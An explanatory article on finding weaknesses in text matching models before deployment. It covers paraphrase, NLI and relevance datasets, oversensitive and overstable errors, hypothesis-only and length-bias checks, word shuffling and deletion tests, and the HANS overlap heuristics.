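# Adversarial examples for text matching models: finding their weaknesses before deployment

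## What text matching is and why small edits matter so much to it

Text matching means deciding how two texts are related in meaning: whether they mean the same thing, whether one follows from the other, or whether one answers the other. Any model or system that does this is a matcher. Search engines, question-and-answer sites and fact-checking tools all use matchers. A matcher can score well on an ordinary test set and still fail on a pair that differs from the test pairs by only a word or two. An adversarial example is an input built or selected to make a model err where a competent reader would not. Testers use these examples to find a matcher's weaknesses before anyone relies on it.

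### The tasks and the datasets behind them

Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two texts mean the same thing. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a paper on a dataset of reordered sentences, gives the matching pair "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" and "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia". When both texts are questions, the task is called question matching. For example, "What is the most populous state in the USA?" asks the same thing as "Which state in the United States has the most people?" The question-and-answer site Quora gave this pair in an announcement reproduced in Baselight's *First Quora Dataset Release*.

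In natural language inference (NLI), a hypothesis may follow from a premise (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction) or do neither (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained these labels to their annotators with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field". The caption entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch" and is neutral toward "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". Unlike with paraphrases, the order of the sentences matters. Swapping the first pair removes the entailment, because animals outdoors need not be dogs.

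Relevance scoring rates how well a passage answers a query. For example, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) uses the query "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" A passage about Tesla's uncles paying for him to leave Gospić for Prague in January 1880 is relevant. "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" is not, although its wording is closer to the query. Definitions of relevance vary. Under the model instructions in *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a document is relevant if it addresses the query or supplies necessary information, while a prompt in *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* (2026) warns against accepting passages that seem related but do not answer the query. A passage with useful background could be relevant under the first definition but not the second, so a tester has to choose a definition before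 calling any output an error.

Three datasets recur in the research. One is the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues built from photo captions. About 2,500 crowd workers read captions without seeing the photos and wrote one hypothesis for each label, which produced 570,152 pairs. Four more people labeled roughly a tenth of these pairs. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases, and all five agreed in 58%. Tying both sentences in a pair to the same scene mostly settles whether they describe the same event. This matters because "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking.

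Captions are short and concrete, however. To cover more of the language, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduces the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents and fiction. The training data leaves out five of the genres so that researchers can measure how well a model handles unfamiliar kinds of text.

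Quora Question Pairs (QQP) consists of questions from Quora. *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* (Sharma, Graesser and colleagues, 2019) counts 404,290 labelled pairs, 63% of them not duplicates. That proportion results from how Quora collected the data. According to the announcement on Baselight, the first sample contained far too many duplicates, so Quora added negative pairs, partly from questions it had listed as related, and warned that the result does not represent what people ask on the site. Some questions also appear in several pairs, which can inflate test scores considerably. A linear classifier using short word sequences reached 78.8% when Sharma and colleagues let questions recur across the training and validation data, but only 65.9% when no question appeared in both, which is hardly better than always answering "not a duplicate".

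### How a matcher reaches its decision

A cross-encoder takes both texts as one input, with a separator marker between them. In its attention layers, each word's representation draws on all the other words in both texts, so the model can compare the word after "from" in one text with the word after "from" in the other. A final layer turns the result into a label or a score. BERT, the language model that Google released in 2018, works this way when trained on pairs of texts.

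Running the model separately on each pair of sentences is slow when there are many pairs. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, calculated that finding the two most similar sentences among 10,000 takes $n(n-1)/2 = 49{,}995{,}000$ runs of the model, or about 65 hours on the hardware of the time. Comparing one new question with the 40 million already on Quora would have taken more than 50 hours.

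An embedding model avoids this by turning each text separately into a vector. The system computes the vectors once and compares them by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the vectors of the two texts. It then accepts a pair as a match if the similarity reaches a cut-off $\tau$ that someone has chosen. With their embedding version of BERT, Reimers and Gurevych cut the 65 hours to about 5 seconds.

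Embedding models can be less accurate because they can compare only what survived in the two vectors. Reimers and Gurevych saw this when models rated how similar two arguments were, using a collection of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. With training and test data from the same topics, the large cross-encoder and the large embedding model both had rank correlations with human ratings of about 0.76. On a topic absent from training, the cross-encoder reached 0.60 and the embedding model 0.53. They attributed this gap to the cross-encoder's ability to compare the two arguments word by word, while an embedding model has to place each unfamiliar argument correctly on its own. These models date from 2019, and the size of the gap can't be applied to current ones, but systems still divide the work between the two types. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) describes embedding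 models and rerankers in the same three sizes, with the rerankers reading the query and document together to order search results.

Those rerankers are themselves large language models, which brings in the remaining way of deciding. A prompted language model receives an instruction and both texts, and its next word is the answer. A system can take that word as it stands, or it can read the numbers behind it. If the prompt allows only "yes" and "no", the model assigns each a raw score, $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark of matchers of all these kinds, gives the usual conversion to a probability:

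$$p_{\text{yes}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})}}$$

The second form, which comes from dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{z_{\text{yes}}}$, shows that only the difference between the two scores matters. *Yuanbao-Reranker* (2026) uses this difference as its relevance score, and the ranking is the same. The difference is more useful to a tester than the printed answer, because an edit may shrink it from 6 to 0.5 and the answer will still be "yes".

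*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on NLI by offering the labels as lettered choices and taking the letter with the highest probability as the answer. The models did poorly on four of the five benchmarks when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding one example improved results greatly, but going beyond three or four helped little. These were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, and no repeat of the comparison on models from 2025 and 2026 has turned up, so newer models may not have this weakness. Even so, the wording of the prompt is part of the matcher when a model is prompted, so a test result applies to the model and prompt together.

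### Adversarial examples for pairs

Research on adversarial examples took off in image classification, where adding noise too faint for people to see can change a classifier's answer without changing what the picture shows. But as Jia and Liang observe, most edits to a sentence do change its meaning, and changing a single word is often enough to do so.

It helps to write the competent reader down as a function. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, use an oracle $O$ that returns the true label of any input. Let $f$ be the matcher, $(a, b)$ a pair that it labels correctly, so that $f(a,b) = O(a,b)$, and $b'$ an edited version of $b$. The new pair is an adversarial example if

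$$f(a,b') \neq O(a,b').$$

This covers two quite different failures, depending on what the edit did to the correct answer. A label-preserving edit leaves it as it was, and a label-changing edit alters it. Jia and Liang call a model *oversensitive* if it reacts to edits of the first kind:

$$O(a,b') = O(a,b) \quad\text{but}\quad f(a,b') \neq f(a,b).$$

They call it *overstable* if it fails to react to edits of the second kind:

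$$O(a,b') \neq O(a,b) \quad\text{but}\quad f(a,b') = f(a,b).$$

Jia and Liang tested reading comprehension systems, which have to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. They appended a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score (a measure of overlap between the given and correct answers) fell from 75% to 36%. The systems failed to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. Jia and Liang called this overstability, in contrast to the oversensitivity of image classifiers.

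In the standard example for pairs, from Zhang and colleagues, $a$ is "Flights from New York to Florida" and $b$ is "Flights to Florida from New York". A matcher correctly accepts $b$ as a paraphrase of $a$.

| Edited text $b'$ | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights to Florida from NYC | match | no match | oversensitivity |
| Flights from Florida to New York | no match | match | overstability |

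The second edit only swaps "to" and "from", so $b$ and $b'$ contain exactly the same words. Any matcher that works from word counts must therefore give both the same answer, and it is overstable here no matter how well it is trained. An embedding model avoids this only if its vectors encode the direction of travel strongly enough to put one version below the cut-off and the other above it.

If there are only two labels and the model classified the original pair correctly, any error on the edited pair is either oversensitivity or overstability. NLI has three labels, so another kind of error is possible, in which an edit turns an entailment into a contradiction and the model changes its prediction to "neutral". Oversensitivity and overstability can each produce either of the errors that a user sees, which are the false match (accepting a pair whose meanings do not stand in the required relation)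 and the missed match (rejecting a pair whose meanings do). In the flights example, oversensitivity produces a missed match and overstability a false one. When the original pair does not match, the reverse is true.

A model can have both weaknesses. Chen and colleagues call oversensitive failures "fickle" and overstable ones "obstinate". They trained BERT on QQP and gave it "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" with a near-copy. The model labeled the pair a duplicate with 92.2% confidence. When "digitized" replaced "digital", it switched to "not a duplicate" with about the same confidence. When "sameness" replaced "difference", it still answered "duplicate", and its confidence rose to 97.6%.

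They also measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly handled inputs for which a search finds an edit that makes the model err. On MNLI, synonym substitution succeeded against BERT for 37% of inputs and antonym substitution for 57%. For RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, the figures were 31% and 56%. The antonym search succeeded more often even though it could change only one word per pair, while the synonym search could change any number, so overstability looks like the larger problem in these models. Some of that difference may be spurious, though, because the method assumes that an antonym always changes the label. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample: "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" still supports having outdoor activities after "great" becomes "bad". The success rate counts a model as wrong when it correctly keeps its answer there.

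The oracle is also an idealisation because readers may disagree about a pair before anyone edits it. $O(a,b)$ then has no settled value, and neither condition applies. Madaan and colleagues looked at 40 MNLI predictions by Llama 3.1 405B that were errors according to the dataset's labels, and all the pairs left some room for interpretation. In one, 31 of 100 annotators agreed with the model. An adversarial example must therefore be valid, meaning that people confirm the label its maker intended, a requirement Jia and Liang already state.

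### What the tester can see of the model

How someone finds adversarial examples depends on their access to the model. A team testing its own model has white-box access, meaning it has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to a small change at each point of the input. A customer of a commercial service usually has black-box access, meaning they can only submit pairs of texts and see the output. An outsider whose text passes through a matcher may learn only whether it got through.

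Black-box testers can have different amounts of access to a model, and Jia and Liang's methods show how much this matters. Averaged over four systems, F1 was 75.7% on the original questions. Adding one randomly chosen distracting sentence, with no queries to the model, lowered it to about 43%. Trying several candidate sentences on the model and keeping the most damaging lowered it to 31.3%. The method that needed the most access built a string of words by trial and error, using many queries and the model's probabilities as well as its answers, and lowered F1 to 6.7%. Part of that last drop came from allowing gibberish, whereas the earlier sentences were grammatical English. Still, seeing probabilities does help a search. A tester who sees only "match" or "no match" can't tell when an edit has nearly worked, but one who sees a similarity score fall from 0.91 to 0.83, with a cut-off of 0.80,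 knows which kind of edit to pursue.

### Why matching attracts this kind of testing

In text matching, the label describes how two texts relate, so a small change to either one can make the label wrong. For example, "flights from Florida to New York" is a fine phrase on its own, but it doesn't match a request for flights in the other direction. Small edits matter less when classifying a single text such as a film review, where changing one word in two hundred seldom turns praise into blame. Because very small edits often change the correct answer in matching, a model that ignores small differences, as it should with typing errors, will often be wrong.

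Shared words make this worse because they are good evidence of a match in the usual data. Zhang and colleagues found about 1,000 QQP pairs in which both questions consist of the same words, and some 80% of them were paraphrases. Sharma and colleagues gave tree-based classifiers only the lengths of the two questions and counts of the words they share. These classifiers averaged 70.7% accuracy, compared with 63.1% for always choosing the more common label. The best model in their comparison, a neural network that ignores word order, reached 83.4% and beat several recurrent networks that use word order. Word overlap is also informative in NLI. With SNLI reduced to entailment or no entailment, Bowman and colleagues got 71.9% from a system that measures how many words must change to turn one sentence into the other, compared with 66% for always guessing the same label.

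Relying on lexical overlap, the share of words that two texts have in common, therefore helps a model both in training and on an ordinary test set drawn from the same source. Overlap is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the labels in a dataset without determining the correct answer. The questions above about the most populous state match although they share only "the", "most", "state" and "in", while the two opposite flights share every word but don't match. No rule that accepts pairs above a set level of overlap can classify both pairs correctly. Researchers have since collected both kinds of hard case. PAWS contains reordered non-paraphrases, and *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) collects paraphrases with as few words in common as possible.

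The last reason is that a matcher's errors can go unnoticed for a long time. A matcher typically makes a decision inside a larger system, such as which documents a search returns, which questions a site merges, or whether an answer cache serves a stored reply to a new question. Users can see a chatbot's mistake on the screen, but they see only the results of a matcher's decision. How much harm an error does depends on the use.

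Quora's case is the best documented. The site wants a single page for each distinct question, so that readers find all the answers in one place and writers reach everyone who is interested. A missed match leaves two pages and splits the answers and the audience between them, a nuisance that an editor can fix later. Quora's announcement does not discuss false matches, but their effect is easy to work out. Someone who asks a new question lands on a page that answers a different one, and if the site has merged the two, the new question may never get an answer. For search and fact-checking, no measurements of the harm from matching errors have turned up, so what follows is reasoning from how such systems work.

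In search, a false match shows the reader a useless passage, which they skip. A missed match is worse, because the reader never sees the document and may conclude that none exists. False matches can do more harm when a language model reads the results and writes the answer, because the model may use the useless passage instead of skipping it.

In fact-checking, by contrast, a false match is much worse than a missed one. Suppose a system accepts a claim when some piece of evidence entails it. If it misses a match, the claim remains unconfirmed and a person has to spend time checking it. If it makes a false match, it certifies a claim that its evidence does not support and attaches a source, which gives readers less reason to check. A report that a drug "reduced" deaths and a claim that it "increased" them differ by a single word. A tester of this system would therefore begin with label-changing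 edits to matching pairs, whereas a tester of the search engine would begin with label-preserving edits to relevant passages.

### The order of the work

Testers usually start with the checks that take the least work, because early results show where to put later effort. Before writing any new pairs, a tester can hide one of the two texts and see how far the score drops, or check how well word overlap alone predicts the labels. If a shortcut turns up, the tester next writes pairs on which it gives the wrong answer, and then sets of pairs that isolate one ability at a time, such as handling negation or numbers. Automatic search, which comes after that, finds failures that nobody thought of, but it also produces many edits whose labels are doubtful, so people have to read the results. If the matcher works with similarity scores, the tester also has to audit the cut-off separately, and if outsiders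 can write one of the texts, the tester has to consider what they would write on purpose. The tester needs the evidence from these steps before looking for the cause of the failures, retraining the model on suitable examples, testing it again on examples not used in the retraining, and deciding whether the remaining errors are acceptable for the intended use.

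## Checking whether the model needs both texts

A matcher has to compare two texts, so it should do badly when one of them is missing or no longer makes sense. The easiest tests remove something a reader would need and measure the remaining accuracy. They require no new pairs or labels. If accuracy barely falls, the remaining text must be enough to predict most of the labels.

### Hiding one of the texts

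In NLI, the tester hides the premise. Nobody can tell whether "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" is true without the premise, so a classifier that sees only hypotheses should do no better than always choosing the most common label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier using only the words and two-word sequences in the hypothesis. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MNLI correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would score 34.3% and 35.4%.

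The classifier succeeds because the crowd workers took shortcuts when writing hypotheses. For an entailment, they often replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "at least". For a neutral hypothesis, they added a plausible detail, so "tall" and "because" became cues. For a contradiction, they used "nobody" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity in a photo. Even "cat" is a cue for contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their worked example described two running dogs as "animals outdoors", and both words are among the strongest cues for entailment. Length is also a cue, since about half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

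A tester can find cue words by counting. For a word $w$ and a label $l$,

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

is the share of hypotheses containing $w$ that have label $l$. With three equally common labels, an uninformative word scores about 0.33. In SNLI, "sleeping" scores 0.88 for contradiction and "Nobody" scores 1.00, according to Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. They trained a neural hypothesis-only model on each of ten NLI datasets, and it beat the most common label on six of them.

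Cue words don't explain the results on all six datasets. One dataset contains sentences in which a program replaced a word, often badly, and there the model seems to have learned to spot bad grammar. Of 50 hypotheses that it correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed. In another dataset, the hypotheses are sentences like "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which can be judged from the meanings of their words alone. The hypothesis-only model reached 86.6% on that dataset, above the best published result for models that read both texts. A tester should therefore look at which pairs the classifier gets right before calling the cause a shortcut.

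To see how much full NLI models benefit from cues in a single text, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into pairs that their classifier got right ("easy") and pairs that it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three models that read both texts scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones, and 87.6% and 64.1% on MNLI. Some of that gap may come from knowledge a model should have, such as that a dog is an animal. For the same reason, Gururangan and colleagues doubt that deleting the easy pairs would repair a dataset. Deleting them would also create new cues. If someone deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

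New models can still learn these cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model on SNLI. Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on these hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on those of other language models than on SNLI, so the language models probably share habits of their own.

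Similarity data can pass the check that SNLI fails. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained RoBERTa to rate how similar two sentences are. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.90 when it was given both sentences and at 0.05 when it was given only one. But this is a weaker test than training a new classifier on single sentences, because a model trained on pairs is less likely to learn how to predict the rating from one sentence.

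### Differences in length

Some cues exist only between the two texts, so hiding one of them can't reveal the problem. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *On Length Divergence Bias in Textual Matching Models*, studied the difference in length,

$$\Delta(T_1, T_2) = \frac{|L_1 - L_2|}{\min(L_1, L_2)},$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the numbers of words in the two texts. In one of their examples, a 10-word report that Microsoft had acquired the startup Maluuba matches a 22-word version with more detail. The difference is $12/10 = 1.2$, and the matcher wrongly rejected the pair. It also accepted a false match between texts of 15 and 19 words, for which the difference is only 0.27.

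Jiang and colleagues sorted the pairs in each of four datasets by the difference in length between the two texts and divided them into four groups. On the QQP test set, 41% of the pairs in the group with the most similar lengths are duplicates, compared with 24% in the group with the least similar lengths. A matcher can therefore gain accuracy on QQP by rejecting pairs of unequal length. To take that advantage away, they removed pairs until duplicates made up 37% of every group, the same as in the test set as a whole. Across four matchers and four datasets, scores were lower in 14 of 16 cases.

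The drops on QQP were small, between 0.6 and 1.5 points, and length may not explain all of them. Rebalancing removed about 3,600 non-duplicates, all from the group with the most unequal lengths, and many of these may be easy for any competent matcher. For the two search datasets, Jiang and colleagues dropped the whole group with the largest length differences instead of rebalancing, which makes the scores before and after harder to compare.

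They correct this by rebalancing the training data in the same way and retraining. BERT then gained 1.3 points on the original QQP test set and 1.7 on the rebalanced one, even though it had fewer training pairs. MatchPyramid, an older neural matcher, gained 6.3 and 7.3 points, while ESIM, another older matcher, lost half a point or less on each. No repeat of this test on models from 2025 or 2026 has turned up, but a tester can run it on current data, since sorting the pairs by length takes only a few lines of code.

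### Shuffling and deleting words

Another kind of test keeps both texts but damages one or both. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, trained BERT and two of its relatives on QQP and chose pairs that the models classified correctly, half of them duplicates. They then shuffled the words of one question in each pair. A model that rejected every shuffled question would agree with the original label 50% of the time, because half of the pairs were non-duplicates anyway. The models agreed with it 83.2% of the time. Pham and colleagues convert this into a word-order sensitivity score,

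$$s = \frac{100 - p}{100 - b} = \frac{100 - 83.2}{100 - 50} \approx 0.34,$$

where $p$ is the accuracy after shuffling and $b$ is chance. If the models kept rejecting all of the non-duplicates, this means that they now rejected only about a third of the duplicates.

Treating a shuffled question as a duplicate isn't clearly a mistake. A person who reads "lung cancer marijuana give you How can smoking?" can guess the intended question and might reasonably do the same. Swapping two nouns is a harder test, since it leaves the question grammatical but often changes its meaning. For example, "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" becomes "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The models' predictions still matched the original label 86.9% of the time after such swaps. These cases are much closer to a false match that could occur in use.

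*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) tested NLI models on 100 shuffled versions of each pair, with no word in its original position. For MNLI pairs that RoBERTa had classified correctly before shuffling, it gave the correct label to 70.7% of the shuffled versions on average. A model that ignored word order would have scored 100%. The paper also reports that RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version for 98.7% of MNLI pairs, but this figure is less informative because a model guessing at random among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

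Two NLI experts labelled 200 sentence pairs whose words had been shuffled, and got 58% and 38% right. RoBERTa got all 200 right, but only because Sinha and colleagues had chosen shuffled versions that it labelled correctly, so the comparison exaggerates its advantage over people.

Instead of moving words, a tester can delete a whole class of them. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, removed all the nouns from MNLI, which produced pairs like this one:

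- Premise: "The intends that with appropriate in developing this."
- Hypothesis: "The discourages to consult with any."

BERT correctly labelled the pair a contradiction, presumably because of "intends" and "discourages". Deleting nouns lowered its accuracy on MNLI from 83.7% to 69.8%, which is still twice what guessing would give. Deleting adverbs lowered it almost as much, by 11.3 points compared with 13.9, although the test set has fewer than a quarter as many adverbs as nouns. The loss of negation may be the reason, since part-of-speech taggers usually class "not" as an adverb.

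The same kind of damage lowered accuracy far more on ANLI, an NLI dataset whose writers tried to fool a model, though the two experiments used different models. In the first of ANLI's three rounds, removing nouns lowered the accuracy of a large RoBERTa model from 73.8% to 43.7%, and shuffling the words lowered it to 35.5%, close to chance. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) later found in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* that accuracy on corrupted data also stayed high for most tasks in GLUE, a collection of benchmarks that includes MNLI and QQP.

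The 2021 paper also recommends swapping the premise and the hypothesis as a check. Unlike most entailments, a contradiction holds in either order. Neutral pairs don't always stay neutral, although the paper says they should. The premise "A dog is running" and the hypothesis "A brown dog is running" are a neutral pair, but swapping them produces an entailment, so the check is safest on contradictions.

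### How much survives in current models

All of these are results from fine-tuned models of 2021 and earlier. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the deletion and shuffling tests on eight language models alongside fine-tuned encoders such as RoBERTa and BERT. They ran four open-weight models themselves and reached the other four through a hosting service. To compare systems that start from different accuracies, they measured retention,

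$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c},$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is accuracy on the intact pairs, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is accuracy on the damaged ones and $c$ is chance. A system that loses nothing has $R = 100$, and one that falls to chance has $R = 0$. RoBERTa, for example, scored 87.8% on intact MNLI pairs and had a retention of 72 without nouns. Chance is 33.3% with three labels, so its accuracy without nouns must have been about

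$$33.3 + 0.72 \times (87.8 - 33.3) \approx 72.5\%.$$

The measured figure was 72.8%, and the difference is due to rounding.

This measure can be misleading when it is based on raw accuracy, because damaged text pushes language models toward one answer. Muse Glimmer 30B gave its most frequent answer to 63% of the intact MNLI pairs and to 96% of those without nouns. A model that answers "neutral" to everything has a retention of zero, even if its "contradiction" scores still help tell the pairs apart because they are higher for real contradictions.

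Centring corrects for this. If $z_i(y)$ is the model's score for answer $y$ on pair $i$, the centred score subtracts that answer's average over all $N$ pairs:

$$\tilde{z}_i(y) = z_i(y) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_j(y).$$

The prediction is the answer with the highest centred score. Suppose "neutral" beats "contradiction" by 2 points on average, but only by 0.5 on a particular pair. The raw answer is "neutral", but after subtracting the averages, "contradiction" leads by 1.5. Centring doesn't use the correct labels. It suits datasets like MNLI, where the labels are about equally common, because if one label really were more frequent, centring would also remove a justified preference for it. On MNLI without nouns, centring raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's retention from 22% to 49%.

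| System | MNLI, intact (%) | MNLI, retention without nouns | ANLI, intact (%) | ANLI, retention without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
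| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The ANLI columns show averages over the dataset's three rounds, and RoBERTa's ANLI figures come from a larger version of the model. Retention is based on raw accuracy for RoBERTa, Mistral and Grok, and on centred accuracy for the rest. Mistral's 36% may therefore be too low.

Every system that answers directly kept between 36% and 72% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference on MNLI, where the two OLMo models, trained on the same data, kept nearly the same share. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept almost as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). It is one model tested on 400 pairs per task, so it is too early to say that reasoning models generally do this.

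### Memorisation or shortcuts

MNLI has been on the web for years, so a language model's training data may include it. The model could then recognise a damaged pair and recall its label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways. They asked Qwen3.8-27B to fill in a hidden word, and it recovered the word about as often for ANLI as for MNLI. They measured the probability the models gave to the rarest words in each dataset, and the OLMo model gave its highest scores to the first two rounds of ANLI, which draw on Wikipedia. They also searched for exact 13-word sequences in training data published for OLMo 2, the predecessor of the OLMo models they tested. They found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round but only 21% of those in MNLI. Longer hypotheses from either dataset seldom appeared.

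Models thus seem to have had more exposure to the premises of the dataset on which they keep less. Within each dataset, exposure made no clear difference either. Of 80 comparisons between pairs whose premise the search had found and pairs whose premise it had not, 7 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 4 expected by chance, and these differences went in both directions. The search would miss reworded copies, though, and nobody outside the companies can search the closed models' training data.

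If shortcuts explain the results, models should lose less on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier can solve (easy pairs) than on the others (hard pairs), as long as the cue words remain. This was true of the three language models with the highest retention on MNLI. When nouns were removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed cue words such as "not", "no" and "never", all three models lost more on easy pairs than on hard ones. The hosted models did not show this pattern on MNLI, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy pairs than on hard ones when nouns were removed. Memorisation therefore remains a possible explanation for the hosted models' results.

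Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not being tested wrote 316 of the hypotheses, 168 in the style of MNLI and 148 under instructions to avoid known cues such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 pairs came from revisions of Wikipedia articles. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and only pairs whose labels matched the intended one stayed in the set.

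Without nouns, all eight models retained more on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). With only nouns and verbs, all seven models tested retained more on the cue-free pairs (62% to 74%) than on the MNLI-style ones (42% to 59%). No model could have memorised these pairs, so shortcuts are the better explanation for both results. But the set of pairs is small, one volunteer labelled most of them, and the cue-free hypotheses are longer. Since all the models were tested on the same pairs, a quirk in those pairs could affect the results for all eight.

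### What a surviving score says about the matcher

High accuracy on damaged pairs shows that a matcher can solve much of the benchmark without comparing the texts, perhaps by using shortcuts. A good score on the intact benchmark is then weak evidence that the matcher compares meanings, though it may still work on real pairs. The eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the intact cue-free pairs, so they can draw inferences when no known cue is available. But a score on a benchmark with cues doesn't show whether a model is drawing inferences or relying on the cues.

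A matcher does not necessarily improve when it starts to fail on nonsense. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be uncertain about shuffled MNLI pairs. The share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on intact pairs barely changed, from 90.5% to 90.8%. There is no evidence that this training helped the model with real sentences whose word order matters, such as those about flights in opposite directions.

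A model can also stay accurate without one of the texts because it learned the answer in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this on 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that pairs each question with passages of evidence. They measured how reliably five models rated "yes" questions above "no" questions. With all the evidence removed, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier trained on the wording of the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models were probably using biomedical knowledge from training.

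This would be a serious weakness in a fact-checking system, which is supposed to report whether the given evidence supports the claim. As the evidence got worse, most of the models also made the more harmful error more often, answering "yes" when the correct answer was "no". A tester can check for the same fault by submitting claims with the evidence left blank and counting how many the system still accepts.

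## Writing pairs that share their words but not their meaning

Deleting or shuffling words can show that a matcher reaches its answers without comparing its two texts, but such damaged sentences are rare in real use. To find errors that could occur there, a tester writes proper sentences on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. If the suspected shortcut is lexical overlap, the tester writes pairs that share their words but not their meaning.

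### HANS and the three overlap heuristics

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built such a test for NLI, called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They suspected that models trained on MNLI rely on three heuristics that each lead them to predict entailment too often.

| Heuristic | Accepts any hypothesis that is | Premise | Wrongly accepted hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
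| Lexical overlap | built only from words in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| Constituent | a complete phrase or clause of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

The heuristics are nested, because a complete clause in the premise is also an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run uses only words from the premise. McCoy and colleagues made sure that no pair written for one heuristic also fell under a narrower one.

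All three heuristics work well on MNLI. In its training data, 2,158 pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise are entailments and 261 are not, so a model that labels every such pair as entailment is right 89% of the time. In about half of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can use another shortcut for those, predicting contradiction whenever a negation disappears, without learning that word order matters.

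HANS consists of 30,000 pairs that a program generated from templates. Each heuristic has five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs per template. One template has the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" and the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. It produces pairs like "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it sounds odd. Where a template depends on how a particular verb behaves, they used only verbs that MNLI contains at least 50 times in each construction needed.

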